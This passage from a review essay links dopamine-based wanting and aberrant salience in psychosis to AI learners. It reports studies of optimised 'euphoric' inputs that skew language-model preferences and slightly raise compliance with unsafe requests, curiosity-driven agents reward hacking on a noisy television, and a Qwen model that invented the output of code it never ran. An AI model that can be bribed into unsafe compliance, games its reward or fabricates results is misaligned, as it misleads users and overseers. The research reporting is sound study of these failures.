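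In 2014, Florian Lesaint and colleagues answered with a model that gives every rat two learning systems. One is model-based and plans a route to the food. The other uses prediction errors to assign a value to each feature of the cage, such as the lever or the tray. This second system dominates in sign-trackers. The model predicted that a longer wait between trials would increase sign-tracking, because rats would check the empty tray more often and its value would fall. Matthew Roesch's laboratory confirmed this in 2018. But in that experiment, the classic prediction-error pattern appeared with short waits, when the rats mostly went to the tray, whereas Flagel had found it in sign-trackers. A model with two systems and adjustable weights can fit both results, but that flexibility makes it harder to test.

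### Optimising an input to be preferred

An effect like that of κ needs no learning at the time it acts, so a change in input or internal activity could in principle produce it in a deployed language model, whose weights are fixed. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety looked for inputs that would change a model's preferences as strongly as possible. They called the most preferred inputs "euphorics", or "AI drugs".

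The study measured what the team calls functional wellbeing, meaning how far a model behaves as though some experiences were good for it and others bad. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, describes the main measure, in which models chose between pairs of experiences, such as helping a user write a medical school letter and helping another fabricate an insurance claim. The team fitted a score to each experience from these choices and compared the scores with the models' choices between states of the world, their ratings of their own state, and their use of a tool that ended the conversation. The measures agreed more in larger models.

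To create euphorics, the team optimised inputs using only the models' answers to forced choices. Ren told *Fortune* that the question was "what do you prefer, A or B" (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*). For text, the team used reinforcement learning to train a writer model to produce descriptions that a model would prefer to others. For images, the program started with random noise, then repeated two steps 500 times: it calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the preference score, and adjusted the pixels to raise the score. The team also optimised soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that enter the network in place of words and need not match any real word.

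With Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open-weight model that accepts images, the optimised picture began with a score of about −2, overtook the best natural photograph at around step 75 and levelled off near 4.5. The finished pictures look like coloured static to people, but models described them as kittens, a smiling woman holding a baby, or a Buddha in a garden. The text euphorics are readable. One written for Qwen 2.5 72B lists sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread and a loved one's hand.

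In a joint ranking of 644 written descriptions and 30 images, models placed the euphoric images above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including one in which cancer is cured. According to the Center for AI Safety's project page, models in "contrived settings" chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. These comparisons were hypothetical, but they show that a preference score can badly misrank outcomes once someone optimises inputs to raise it.

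### What the "addiction-like" result was

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that euphorics can cause "addiction-like behavior" with repeated drug-seeking. In the experiment, models repeatedly chose among four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to unpleasant natural images, and one to images optimised to be disliked. Each model had to try every option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric option 61, 82 and 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent expected by chance.

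These models found the option they preferred and mostly returned to it. A consistent chooser without any addiction would have tried each option once and then picked its favourite, choosing it on about 97 of the 100 rounds. The models lost nothing by choosing it, and they could have kept doing so without repetition increasing the dose or their desire for it. Gioino's article describes "human-like levels of addiction", but an experiment on free choice among pictures cannot establish that. A model that kept choosing an option despite losses, as language models that bet compulsively do, would be a closer match.

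A second experiment did offer euphorics as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, which models usually refuse. Each request came with a euphoric image as a reward, a disliked image as a threat, or a neutral image. Compliance was highest with the reward, but the effect was usually below 10 percentage points and in most cases below 5. Compliance was lowest with the threat. If the threat was for refusing, a model trying to avoid the disliked image should have complied more. The results fit a simpler explanation, that pleasant images make a model slightly more agreeable and unpleasant ones make it less so.

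### Do wanting and liking come apart in language models?

Choice and pleasure moved together with euphorics, whereas they should separate in people with sensitised wanting. The images were optimised only for preference, yet the models' average self-rating also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their open-ended writing became more cheerful. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not fall appreciably, so the images were not simply confusing the models. Ren and colleagues take the agreement between the measures as evidence that they reflect one underlying property.

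That is reasonable up to a point, but none of the measures is as independent as a rat's lip-licking. Asking a model which experience it prefers is already partly asking what it likes, and the model answers in words, as it does when it rates its mood. If static makes a model "see" kittens and a laughing baby, it will probably write cheerful sentences and report a good mood for the same reason that it likes the picture. In Gioino's article, the bioethicist Jeff Sebo raised the related doubt that a model may be playing a character and expressing what a helpful assistant would feel.

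Other studies changed models' choices without changing the words they read. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write about two "zones" with meaningless names, six times each, and then choose between them. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of activity to a network's internal signals. Their pattern was the difference between a model's average activity on happy passages and on distressed ones, after removing patterns also common in neutral text. In the strictest version, the model wrote everything without steering. It then processed the same text again with steering on only for passages about one zone, and off for the choice. The text was identical in every condition, but the stored results of processing it differed.

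Models tended to choose the zone linked to the positive pattern and avoid the one linked to the negative pattern, and larger doses had larger effects. The result was robust in five of seven open-weight models. Random patterns of equal strength had much smaller effects, centred near zero. So something like value can attach to a cue without appearing in the text. This value may not concern the model's own state, though, because the steering had just as much effect when the model predicted the choice of another person who had never visited either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the induced state as a property of the zone. That is compatible with incentive salience, which also belongs to a cue, but wanting in animals drives the animal's own behaviour rather than its predictions about strangers.

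They also let one model, OLMo-2-32B, control the steering itself. It regularly removed the negative pattern, more often at higher doses and significantly more often than it removed random patterns. It did not turn on the positive pattern more often than when nothing had been imposed on it. This looks more like escape from something unpleasant than like drug-seeking.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that injecting a pattern associated with pain into Qwen2.5-7B changed the model's actions without increasing its reports of pain. The model could press buttons that were described as relieving its pain but would harm the user. The effect was not specific to pain. A sadness pattern raised the rates of the two harmful choices to 39.6 and 24.3 per cent, and a random pattern raised them to 35.6 and 26.7 per cent. Because random interference produced nearly the same behaviour, the result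 is poor evidence that the model wants relief.

The evidence on models' preferences without steering is also uneven. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment. The two correlated reliably, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others, and small changes to the tests altered some of the answers. A gap between what a model says and what it chooses could therefore come from inconsistency. It would show wanting without liking only if it were systematic, with the model choosing one kind of outcome more often while its reports of how pleasant that outcome is stayed the same.

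### A learned craving or an adversarial input?

The method for making image euphorics comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs with small, calculated changes that make a network give a wrong answer. An adversarial example can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, and a euphoric makes a model rank static above a cure for cancer. Both work on first exposure, without the network having had any rewarding experience with the input, whereas sensitisation builds up over repeated doses.

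Networks trained to judge quality have the same weakness. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to attack reward models and found nonsense that leading ones scored above meaningful answers. The reward models are unlikely to have seen that particular nonsense before, so they probably hadn't learned to value it specifically. Image euphorics have little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* suggests that they depend on judgements peculiar to each model. They may equally exploit accidental features of one network's weights, and the failure to transfer is consistent with both explanations.

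The text euphorics are different because people can read them and see why a model trained on human writing would rate them highly. The optimisation probably exaggerated a preference the model had already learned.

Berg and Kaiser's comparison of OLMo-2-32B at successive stages of training suggests when models learn to act on such preferences. The hidden positive or negative pattern had almost no effect on the choices of the base model, which had learned only to predict text, and a small effect after training on example answers. The effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it fits the idea that preference training links a pleasant representation to a choice. An image euphoric could then exploit that link without the model having learned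 to want the image.

The comparison between euphoric images and drugs has some merit, because drugs also exploit a reward system that evolved for other things. But in Robinson and Berridge's theory, a drug also changes that system, so the same cue triggers stronger wanting after a hundred doses than after one. Repeatedly showing euphoric images to a deployed language model doesn't change its weights.

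## Psychosis as false salience

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, dopamine gives drug cues too much pull. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur argued in *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience* (2003) that in psychosis, dopamine gives a similar pull to things that predict nothing, such as a stranger's glance or a newscaster's lapel pin. Brain scans have since confirmed that people with psychosis make and release too much dopamine, but have given much less support to the idea that excessive prediction errors cause delusions.

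### Kapur's proposal

Psychosis here means delusions, which are fixed false beliefs, and hallucinations. It is the hallmark of schizophrenia but also occurs in mania and after heavy stimulant use. In Berridge and Robinson's view, dopamine cells normally respond to events that matter, which makes those events attractive or threatening. Kapur proposed that before a psychotic episode the cells also release dopamine at moments unrelated to what is going on around the person. Whatever the person is seeing or thinking about then seems important, an effect called aberrant salience.

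Trivial things sometimes catch everyone's attention, but in people who become psychotic the experience continues for days or even years. They describe sharpened senses, fascination with insignificant things and a feeling of "some overwhelming significance". They grow anxious and look for an explanation, and the delusion is the one they find. It brings relief and then guides what they notice, so they see further proof in headlines and strangers' faces. Since people build the explanation from their own fears and culture, one chemical fault can produce many different delusions. Kapur suggested that a patient in Toronto might suspect the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Hallucinations arise more directly, when a memory or inner voice becomes so salient that it seems to come from outside.

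The slow build-up fits the effects of stimulants. One dose of amphetamine does not make most healthy people psychotic, but repeated use can. In people who have already had a psychotic episode, a single dose can briefly bring back their own symptoms.

The antipsychotic drugs in use when Kapur wrote all block dopamine receptors. In 1956, Courvoisier gave one of these drugs to rats that had learned to avoid a bell because it signalled a shock. The rats stopped avoiding the bell, although they could still move normally and reacted to the shock itself. Kapur argued that the drugs dampen salience in patients too, without removing their delusions. The blockade reaches a steady level within days, but improvement takes weeks, and one of the first things patients report is that the delusion "doesn't bother me as much". Some remain convinced for years that the voices really spoke. If patients stop the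 drug, the old delusion becomes salient again, so a man who feared police from "the 52nd division" will probably fear them again in a relapse.

If this account is right, psychotherapy should add to the effect of the drugs, because patients still have to work their way out of the belief, and no drug should cure a long-standing delusion overnight. Kapur also suspected that the drugs dampen ordinary desires, which would explain why even healthy volunteers dislike taking them. He did not try to explain why dopamine release goes wrong or what causes the apathy and poor concentration that often accompany schizophrenia. The idea was not entirely new. *On Biology, Phenomenology, and Pharmacology in Schizophrenia*, a 2004 letter, pointed out that its writer and colleagues had proposed something similar in 1991.

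### Bias, noise or too much weight

Kapur described salience in words and preferred incentive salience to prediction errors as an account of dopamine. Later researchers restated his theory in terms of a fault in the prediction error, δ, but disagreed about what the fault was.

One possibility is an upward bias, so that events seem better or more important than they are. Another is noise, which pushes errors up or down at random. The remaining possibility is that the errors are correct but count for too much. In Bayesian theories of the brain, how far an error changes a belief depends on precision, a measure of reliability equal to one divided by the variance. The share of the error that the learner adds to its belief is

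weight = precision of the evidence / (precision of the evidence + precision of the prior belief)

If the evidence has a precision of 1 and the prior belief has a precision of 9, the evidence gets a weight of 0.1. That weight rises to 0.5 if the brain overestimates the precision of the evidence as 9, or underestimates the precision of the prior belief as 1.

Suppose a man sees a stranger in a red scarf, and something worth 1 happens just afterwards by coincidence. He sees the scarf nine more times and nothing follows. His estimate of the scarf's value starts at 0, which is its true value, and a healthy learner gives each prediction error a weight of 0.1.

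| Learner | Value after the coincidence | After nine uneventful sightings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Adds 0.5 to every error | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.04 ± 0.22 | 0 ± 0.23 |
| Gives errors a weight of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0 |

Only the bias makes the scarf permanently important, though the overvaluation is bounded. But a constant bias does the same for every other irrelevant object, so it cannot explain why one scarf stands out. Noise makes some objects stand out, but it makes as many seem bad as good, and the affected objects keep changing. Curiosity-driven AI agents can have a related problem with random events. The learner that gives errors too much weight jumps to a conclusion after one coincidence and drops it almost as fast.

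Kapur's mistimed bursts would combine bias and noise. If a burst of 5 accompanies one sighting in ten, the average bias is still 0.5, but an object that coincides with a burst gains 0.5 at once while the others gain nothing. A bias in reward errors alone is also hard to reconcile with the most common delusions, which are paranoid, because it should make irrelevant things attractive. Kapur avoided this problem by proposing that dopamine can make things either attractive or threatening, which is one reason his theory is hard to translate into a single reward error.

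### Dopamine and salience before the first episode

Positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the brain, can estimate the striatum's capacity to make dopamine. *Aberrant Salience, Information Processing, and Dopaminergic Signaling* (Howes, Hird and colleagues, 2020) reviewed such studies in people at clinical high risk of psychosis. In two studies, with 24 and 26 people at risk, this capacity was about 0.8 standard deviations higher than in healthy controls. In a third, nine people who went on to develop psychosis differed from controls by 1.18 standard deviations. The samples are small, but studies of patients also found large increases.

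The location fits poorly with Kapur's account, which emphasised the mesolimbic pathway to the ventral striatum, a region closely involved in motivation. In people at risk, the extra capacity was in areas of the dorsal striatum connected with thinking and movement, while the ventral part looked normal. The main changes in patients were also dorsal.

*Adaptive and aberrant reward prediction signals in the human brain* (Roiser, Stephan and colleagues, 2010) describes a game that tests whether people find irrelevant things salient. The pictures in the game differ in more than one way, but only one of the differences predicts money. A player who responds to an irrelevant difference shows aberrant salience. In an earlier study, patients with symptoms of schizophrenia showed it, but patients without symptoms did not.

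Results in people at risk are less consistent. When Roiser's group tested 18 people at risk and 18 controls, those at risk rated the irrelevant features as more predictive, but their reaction times showed no such bias. Smieskova and colleagues found no difference in behaviour among 34 people at risk, 29 patients in their first episode and 19 controls. Howes and colleagues attribute the inconsistency partly to Kapur's loose definition of salience, which allowed researchers to test it with many different tasks.

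### Measured prediction errors

If exaggerated errors cause delusions, the brain's response to prediction errors should be strongest in the most deluded patients. *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?* (García-León, Fuentes-Claramonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 78 patients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and 43 healthy people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, with a new pair every 16 trials. In half of the pairs, one symbol paid ten cents on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 20 per cent. In the rest, both paid half the time. The team used Q-learning to estimate each person's prediction error at every outcome, then looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with it.

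Patients and controls differed only in two small areas at the back of the brain, which have no known role in reward. Among the patients, those with more severe delusions had weaker responses to prediction errors in the caudate nucleus (part of the dorsal striatum), the thalamus and much of the frontal cortex. The pattern was similar for patients who often felt that remarks or events referred to them, the experience closest to Kapur's idea. If prediction errors were biased upward, both groups of patients should have had stronger responses.

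All the patients were taking antipsychotics, but the link to delusions covered larger areas of the brain after adjusting for dose. Weak signals also appear without medication. Ermakova, Knolle and colleagues (2018), in *Abnormal reward prediction-error signalling in antipsychotic naive individuals with first-episode psychosis*, studied 14 first-episode patients, 30 people at risk and 39 controls. Error signals in the midbrain were weakest in the patients and intermediate in people at risk. But meta-analyses differ. One, covering ten studies, found no reliable difference between patients with schizophrenia and controls. Another, covering a partly different set of 14 studies, found a weaker response in the striatum and stronger responses in parts of the cortex.

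García-León and colleagues discuss two ways to defend the theory. The first, suggested by Georg Juckel and colleagues, is that chaotic dopamine release creates noise that drowns out the response to real rewards. Noise added to a signal makes it harder to measure but doesn't lower its average strength, so this explanation works only if the noise also weakens the response itself. The second is that fMRI, which takes seconds to register a change, may miss dopamine bursts that last a fraction of a second.

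Another problem is that the task measured responses to real wins and disappointments, while Kapur's theory concerns dopamine released when nothing important has happened. This analysis would not have counted a dopamine burst during a blank screen as a prediction error. The result is therefore strong evidence against a general exaggeration of reward errors, but much weaker evidence against mistimed ones.

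### Learning false causes

Blocking tests the theory more directly, because it measures whether people learn about a cue that adds no new information. In *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024) asked healthy people and people at high risk of psychosis, among others, to play an allergist working out which foods make a patient ill. Once participants have learned that bananas cause the allergy, a reaction to bananas and mushrooms together gives them no reason to blame the mushrooms. Earlier research had shown that people prone to delusion-like beliefs tend to blame the mushrooms anyway, and that their brains produce error signals even when the reaction is fully predicted. Stimulating dopamine cells when an expected reward arrives has a similar effect in rats.

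Participants who strongly held odd but non-paranoid beliefs, such as that events carry personal messages, learned about the blocked food. They learned normally about a control food that nothing had blocked. A general upward bias probably doesn't explain this, because it should have increased learning about both foods, unless learning about the control food was already near its limit. In the team's model, the difference came from how these people divided learning between foods eaten together. Paranoid participants also learned about the blocked food, but they learned too little about the control food, which suggests a broader learning problem. The comparison uses only one answer per food from each participant, given on the first test trial, so individual scores must be noisy.

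The same people played a card game with three decks. A win gave 100 points, a loss took away 50, and the best deck changed once a player had found it. Paranoid participants often switched decks right after a win. In Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues' model, they switched because they believed the game itself was unstable. They did not seem to be giving too much weight to new evidence, because paranoia was associated with low learning rates in both tasks.

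Studies of belief updating conflict on the same point. *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder* (2025) cites some in which people with psychosis switched too readily and others in which they stuck with old choices. In an online experiment reported in *Computational mechanisms of belief updating in relation to psychotic-like experiences* (2023), people who reported more such experiences changed their beliefs less after an error. Theorists also disagree. According to *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026), people with schizophrenia may give their expectations too much weight and their senses too little, which is the reverse of what the faulty learner in the table does.

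For hallucinations, the evidence favours strong expectations over biased reward errors. In experiments, people prone to hallucinations report absent sounds more often and with more confidence. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025) simulated listeners who had to detect a faint sound. Simulated listeners that learned more from positive reward errors than from negative ones became more confident in their false reports but were no more inclined to report a sound. Both effects appeared when the same bias applied to errors about whether a sound had occurred, and also when listeners began by expecting a sound and learned slowly.

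### Criticism and defence

*20 years of aberrant salience in psychosis* reviews Kapur's specific predictions about which dopamine circuits go wrong in psychosis and how behaviour changes, and finds them inadequate. It favours newer theories in which dopamine helps people form beliefs, revise them under uncertainty, and settle on the best explanation of what they observed. These theories would keep Kapur's link between brain chemistry and experience but drop his emphasis on motivation.

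The theory still has defenders, including the psychiatrist Toshiya Murai, who in *Schizophrenia as the Aberrant Salience Syndrome* (2025) calls it one of the most convincing explanations of delusions. Howes and colleagues had already proposed a different mechanism, in which the underlying fault may be a loss of precision in the cortex, and the brain may even produce extra dopamine to strengthen its weakened expectations. This could accommodate dopamine changes outside the ventral striatum, but it makes dopamine a response to the problem and perhaps not its source.

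A 2014 review by Griffiths and colleagues judged the evidence broadly supportive of the prediction-error account but found fault with several studies, which the prediction-error theorists Corlett and Fletcher defended in *Delusions and prediction error* (2015). Buck and colleagues object that researchers can use "aberrant salience" to explain almost any result, because the phrase does not refer to a particular computation. They do not reject the idea, though, and one of their successful simulations, which learned faster when a sound was also rewarded, is broadly consistent with it.

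### Why delusions persist

Delusions often last for years, although a simple learner should get rid of a false belief. In the table, the healthy learner's interest in the scarf has fallen by more than half after nine uneventful sightings, and the learner that gives errors too much weight loses interest even sooner. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, found 74 models relevant to why delusions persist, but only two devoted to it.

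Corlett, Fletcher, Frith and others have argued that false prediction errors persist because nothing in the world causes them, so no explanation can make them stop. On this account, a patient who keeps revising the explanation drifts further from reality. Learning cannot eliminate these errors, just as it cannot eliminate Redish's non-compensable error, but they need not push any one value steadily upwards. The account also predicts that beliefs will keep changing, whereas the core of a delusion usually stays the same.

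A popular solution places the weak and strong beliefs at different levels. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018) suggests that patients may give too little weight to simple expectations about what they will see or hear, and too much to abstract beliefs about what it means. Weak expectations would make coincidences seem surprising, and a strong belief would then explain them all. If that belief has a precision of 99 and each contrary event a precision of 1, each error has a weight of 0.01, and it takes 69 contrary events to halve the belief. At a weight of 0.1, it would take seven. Lincoln and colleagues object that the theory doesn't explain why the imbalance should occur only at certain levels, or why it doesn't distort many more of a patient's beliefs.

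Contrary evidence may also change a belief other than the delusion. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (2016) gives the example of someone with Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a loved one. When relatives hug the supposed impostor, the patient concludes that they are part of the plot. The hug produces an error, but the patient resolves it by revising a belief about the relatives, so the delusion survives and explains more than before. A learner with only one value for each cue can't do this, because the error can only change that value.

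Some people never encounter evidence against their delusions. A man who thinks his neighbours want to harm him may stay indoors and never discover that they don't, much as most of Prasad's anxious agents kept avoiding the feared route. Treatments that reduce such avoidance have shown promise, which gives this account some indirect support. But many deluded people do not withdraw from others, and avoidance explains grandiose delusions poorly because they often involve no fear. Kapur suggested that relief may also strengthen a delusion, but Lincoln and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested this directly.

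Delusions may also persist because of how memory works. Extinction usually leaves the original memory of a cue intact and adds a new one that competes with it. Recalling a memory can also make it temporarily changeable before the brain stores it again. *Understanding delusions* (2009) applied this research to delusions, and Corlett and colleagues later proposed that false prediction errors remind patients of a delusion without disproving it, so each reminder strengthens the memory. The finding that people with delusions are worse at recalling that a feared cue has become safe supports this account. However, Lincoln and colleagues point out that researchers don't know when a reminder will strengthen a memory instead of weakening it, and that reminders may sometimes help extinction.

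A surviving memory could also explain why the same delusion often returns after remission, which even Lincoln and colleagues' combined framework does not fully explain. Mice relearn an extinguished cue within a few trials, and a patient whose dopamine rises again might recover an old fear just as quickly. But a delusion is an elaborate belief, often with its own supporting arguments, so its return is only weak evidence that it is stored the way a mouse's memory of a cue is.

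## AI systems that learn from noise

If faulty prediction errors can make a stranger's scarf seem important, an artificial learner that receives meaningless signals might also learn to pursue meaningless things. Researchers have tested this with agents that earn a reward whenever they fail to predict what they see, and with language models whose rewards depend on a coin toss. Random pictures distracted the agents, as expected, but some of the language models unexpectedly scored much higher on mathematics tests.

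### Rewarding an agent for its own errors

An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long maze may never reach it, and then has nothing to learn from. A curiosity bonus is an extra reward that encourages the agent to explore. A second network, the forward model, predicts what the agent will see next from what it sees now and the action it takes. The agent then earns

bonus = (prediction − what it actually saw)²

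Most versions compare compact summaries of the pictures instead of raw pixels. The error is about what the agent will see, so it differs from δ, which is about value.

Suppose a corridor always leads to the same blue room, and the forward model's prediction error starts at 1 and shrinks by a fifth with each visit. If the bonus is the squared error, it is 1 on the first visit, 0.64 on the second and 0.018 on the tenth, by which time the agent does better to look elsewhere. Now suppose a television shows either +1 or −1 at random, with the numbers standing in for pictures. Even the best possible prediction, 0, gives a squared error of 1 every time, so the bonus is still 1 on the thousandth viewing.

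In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 games and other simulated environments with a curiosity bonus as their only reward. With one method of summarising the screen images, the curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and one agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict.

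The team then built a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the far end. Agents without the bonus never found the goal, while agents with it typically learned to reach it every time. When the team added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

The forward model's error persists while the agent watches television, but δ disappears once the critic learns to expect the bonus. If the bonus is 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the value of watching for ever levels off at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Even a bonus of 0.01 per step would make endless viewing worth 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent has therefore correctly learned the value of a flawed reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes television-watching as reward hacking because the bonus is supposed to measure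 the value of new information, and random pictures provide none. Metoyer points out that a bonus for prediction error, unlike the reward from the relief button, has no cap, so the longer an agent watches, the more it collects.

Burda and colleagues note that prediction errors can also persist in a world that isn't random, if the agent's forward model is weak or the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

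### Remedies for the noisy television

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward for artificial curiosity in 1991 and a solution to its main weakness in the same year. He suggested rewarding learning progress, meaning the fall in error. In the example above, the second visit to the blue room would earn 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and a second look at the television would earn nothing.

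Progress is harder to measure with real pictures because prediction errors on them vary by chance, so an agent may need many viewings to tell whether it is learning. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) revives the approach with a method called learning progress monitoring. The paper still describes reliable exploration near noisy televisions as an open problem, and states that when a method is slow to recognise noise, the noise dominates early exploration and wastes many samples.

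Other remedies try to remove the noise before it reaches the bonus. One trains the picture summaries to keep only what the agent's actions affect. This should screen out a television that flickers by itself, but it fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent's actions then change the picture. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) instead trains the summaries of neighbouring frames to be as similar as possible. The summaries of random pictures then all end up close to one average, which the forward model can easily predict. Useful details that change quickly may disappear as well. A third remedy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the part of the error that learning cannot remove, and leaves it out of the reward.

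Basing rewards on visit counts avoids the need for a forward model, since a place the agent has often seen brings little reward even if it is unpredictable. This works in small grid worlds but becomes impractical when almost every view is unique. *BAMDP Shaping* gives an example in which a related defence fails. An agent may ignore a television that switches among a few preset pictures, but watch forever if each picture is new. The paper proposes rewarding the agent when its prediction error rises and penalising it when the error falls. The agent then gets a bonus for turning towards the television, a penalty of about the same size for turning away, and nothing more for continuing to watch. The bonus and penalty cancel much as rewards do in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of relief.

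Curiosity can also cause harm without any noise. As a control in the 2026 study of simulated disorders, Prasad trained agents with random network distillation, which gives a bonus for unfamiliar views. In a grid world with lava, ordinary agents always reached the goal, but agents with the bonus reached it only 6 per cent of the time because they kept entering the lava as they explored. Filtering out randomness perfectly would not have prevented this, since lava is entirely predictable once an agent has learned about it.

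### Language models that improve on random rewards

The second case concerns training on mathematics problems, in which a program normally gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program with a coin toss and trained several models by group relative policy optimisation.

The most striking result came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. It initially scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

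| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Those with a final answer in the required format | 13.8 |
| Half of them, at random | 21.4 |

Random rewards did not generally help other model families. Meta's Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, performed the same or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a harder contest written after all the models' training data had been collected.

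Random rewards strengthened a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59 per cent, which accounts for 10 of the 21.4 points gained. Shao and colleagues found that a second habit also mattered, because the model improved when they rewarded it only for not repeating itself.

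The same habit of writing code harms other models. A version of OLMo2 trained on example answers wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but only 21 per cent of those were correct, compared with 40 per cent of its answers without code. Strengthening the habit would therefore not help it.

Qwen also achieved much of the improvement without any training. Starting each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4 per cent, and a prompt of meaningless Latin placeholder text raised it to 68.8, compared with 70.8 after training on random rewards. The low starting score evidently reflected the prompt more than the model's ability.

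### How clipping could turn noise into a push

Even if most of the rewarded answers happened to be correct, that would not explain the result, because advantages compare answers within a group. If most of the answers the coin toss rewards are correct, most of those it doesn't reward are correct too. Averaged over many tosses, training therefore discourages correct answers as much as it encourages them.

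Shao and colleagues proposed that a safety feature called clipping upsets this balance. Training updates the model several times on each batch of answers it writes. Clipping limits how far these updates can move the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) from its value when the model wrote the batch. Once the probability is more than 20 per cent above that original value, rewards stop raising it, but penalties can still lower it. Once it is more than 20 per cent below, penalties stop lowering it, but rewards can still raise it.

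Take a common token with a probability of 0.85 and a rare one with 0.02, and suppose each answer has an equal chance of an advantage of +1 or −1:

| Original probability | Probability after some updates | Push if rewarded | Push if penalised | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

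Clipping resists changes to a rare token's probability in both directions, but for a common token with a probability of 0.85 it resists only decreases, because the upper limit would be 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. Clipping can therefore raise a common token's probability but never lower it. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so small gains can build up until the model almost always does what it used to do most of the time.

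When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards did not improve scores on average, and the use of code did not grow as it had with clipping on. But individual runs varied greatly, and a few still reached high scores.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. Their unclipped runs often improved and their clipped runs sometimes declined. Clipping did make the model's answers less varied, as Shao's account predicts, but scores rose both when variety fell and when it grew. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution.

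The size comparison is not decisive evidence against clipping, because a small steady push can eventually match larger random ones. Random pushes mostly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of a steady push grows in proportion to that number. A steady push one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17² = 289 updates, fewer than these experiments used. The conflicting runs are stronger evidence against clipping, but both teams saw large differences between runs, so a handful on each side cannot establish whether clipping is the explanation. Shao and colleagues still attributed their results to clipping when they revised the paper in February 2026.

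### Memorised answers, strong models and lucky runs

Another explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems it completed none. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

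They also traced much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 to the chat template, the fixed formatting around each question. The template lowered the untrained model's score, and training largely restored it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize several such studies, arguing that training should at least beat what a good prompt achieves without training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for signs of memory in the training process. In a model that had seen the test problems, meaningless rewards made the answers easier for the model to predict but the questions harder, which suggests it was retrieving stored answers.

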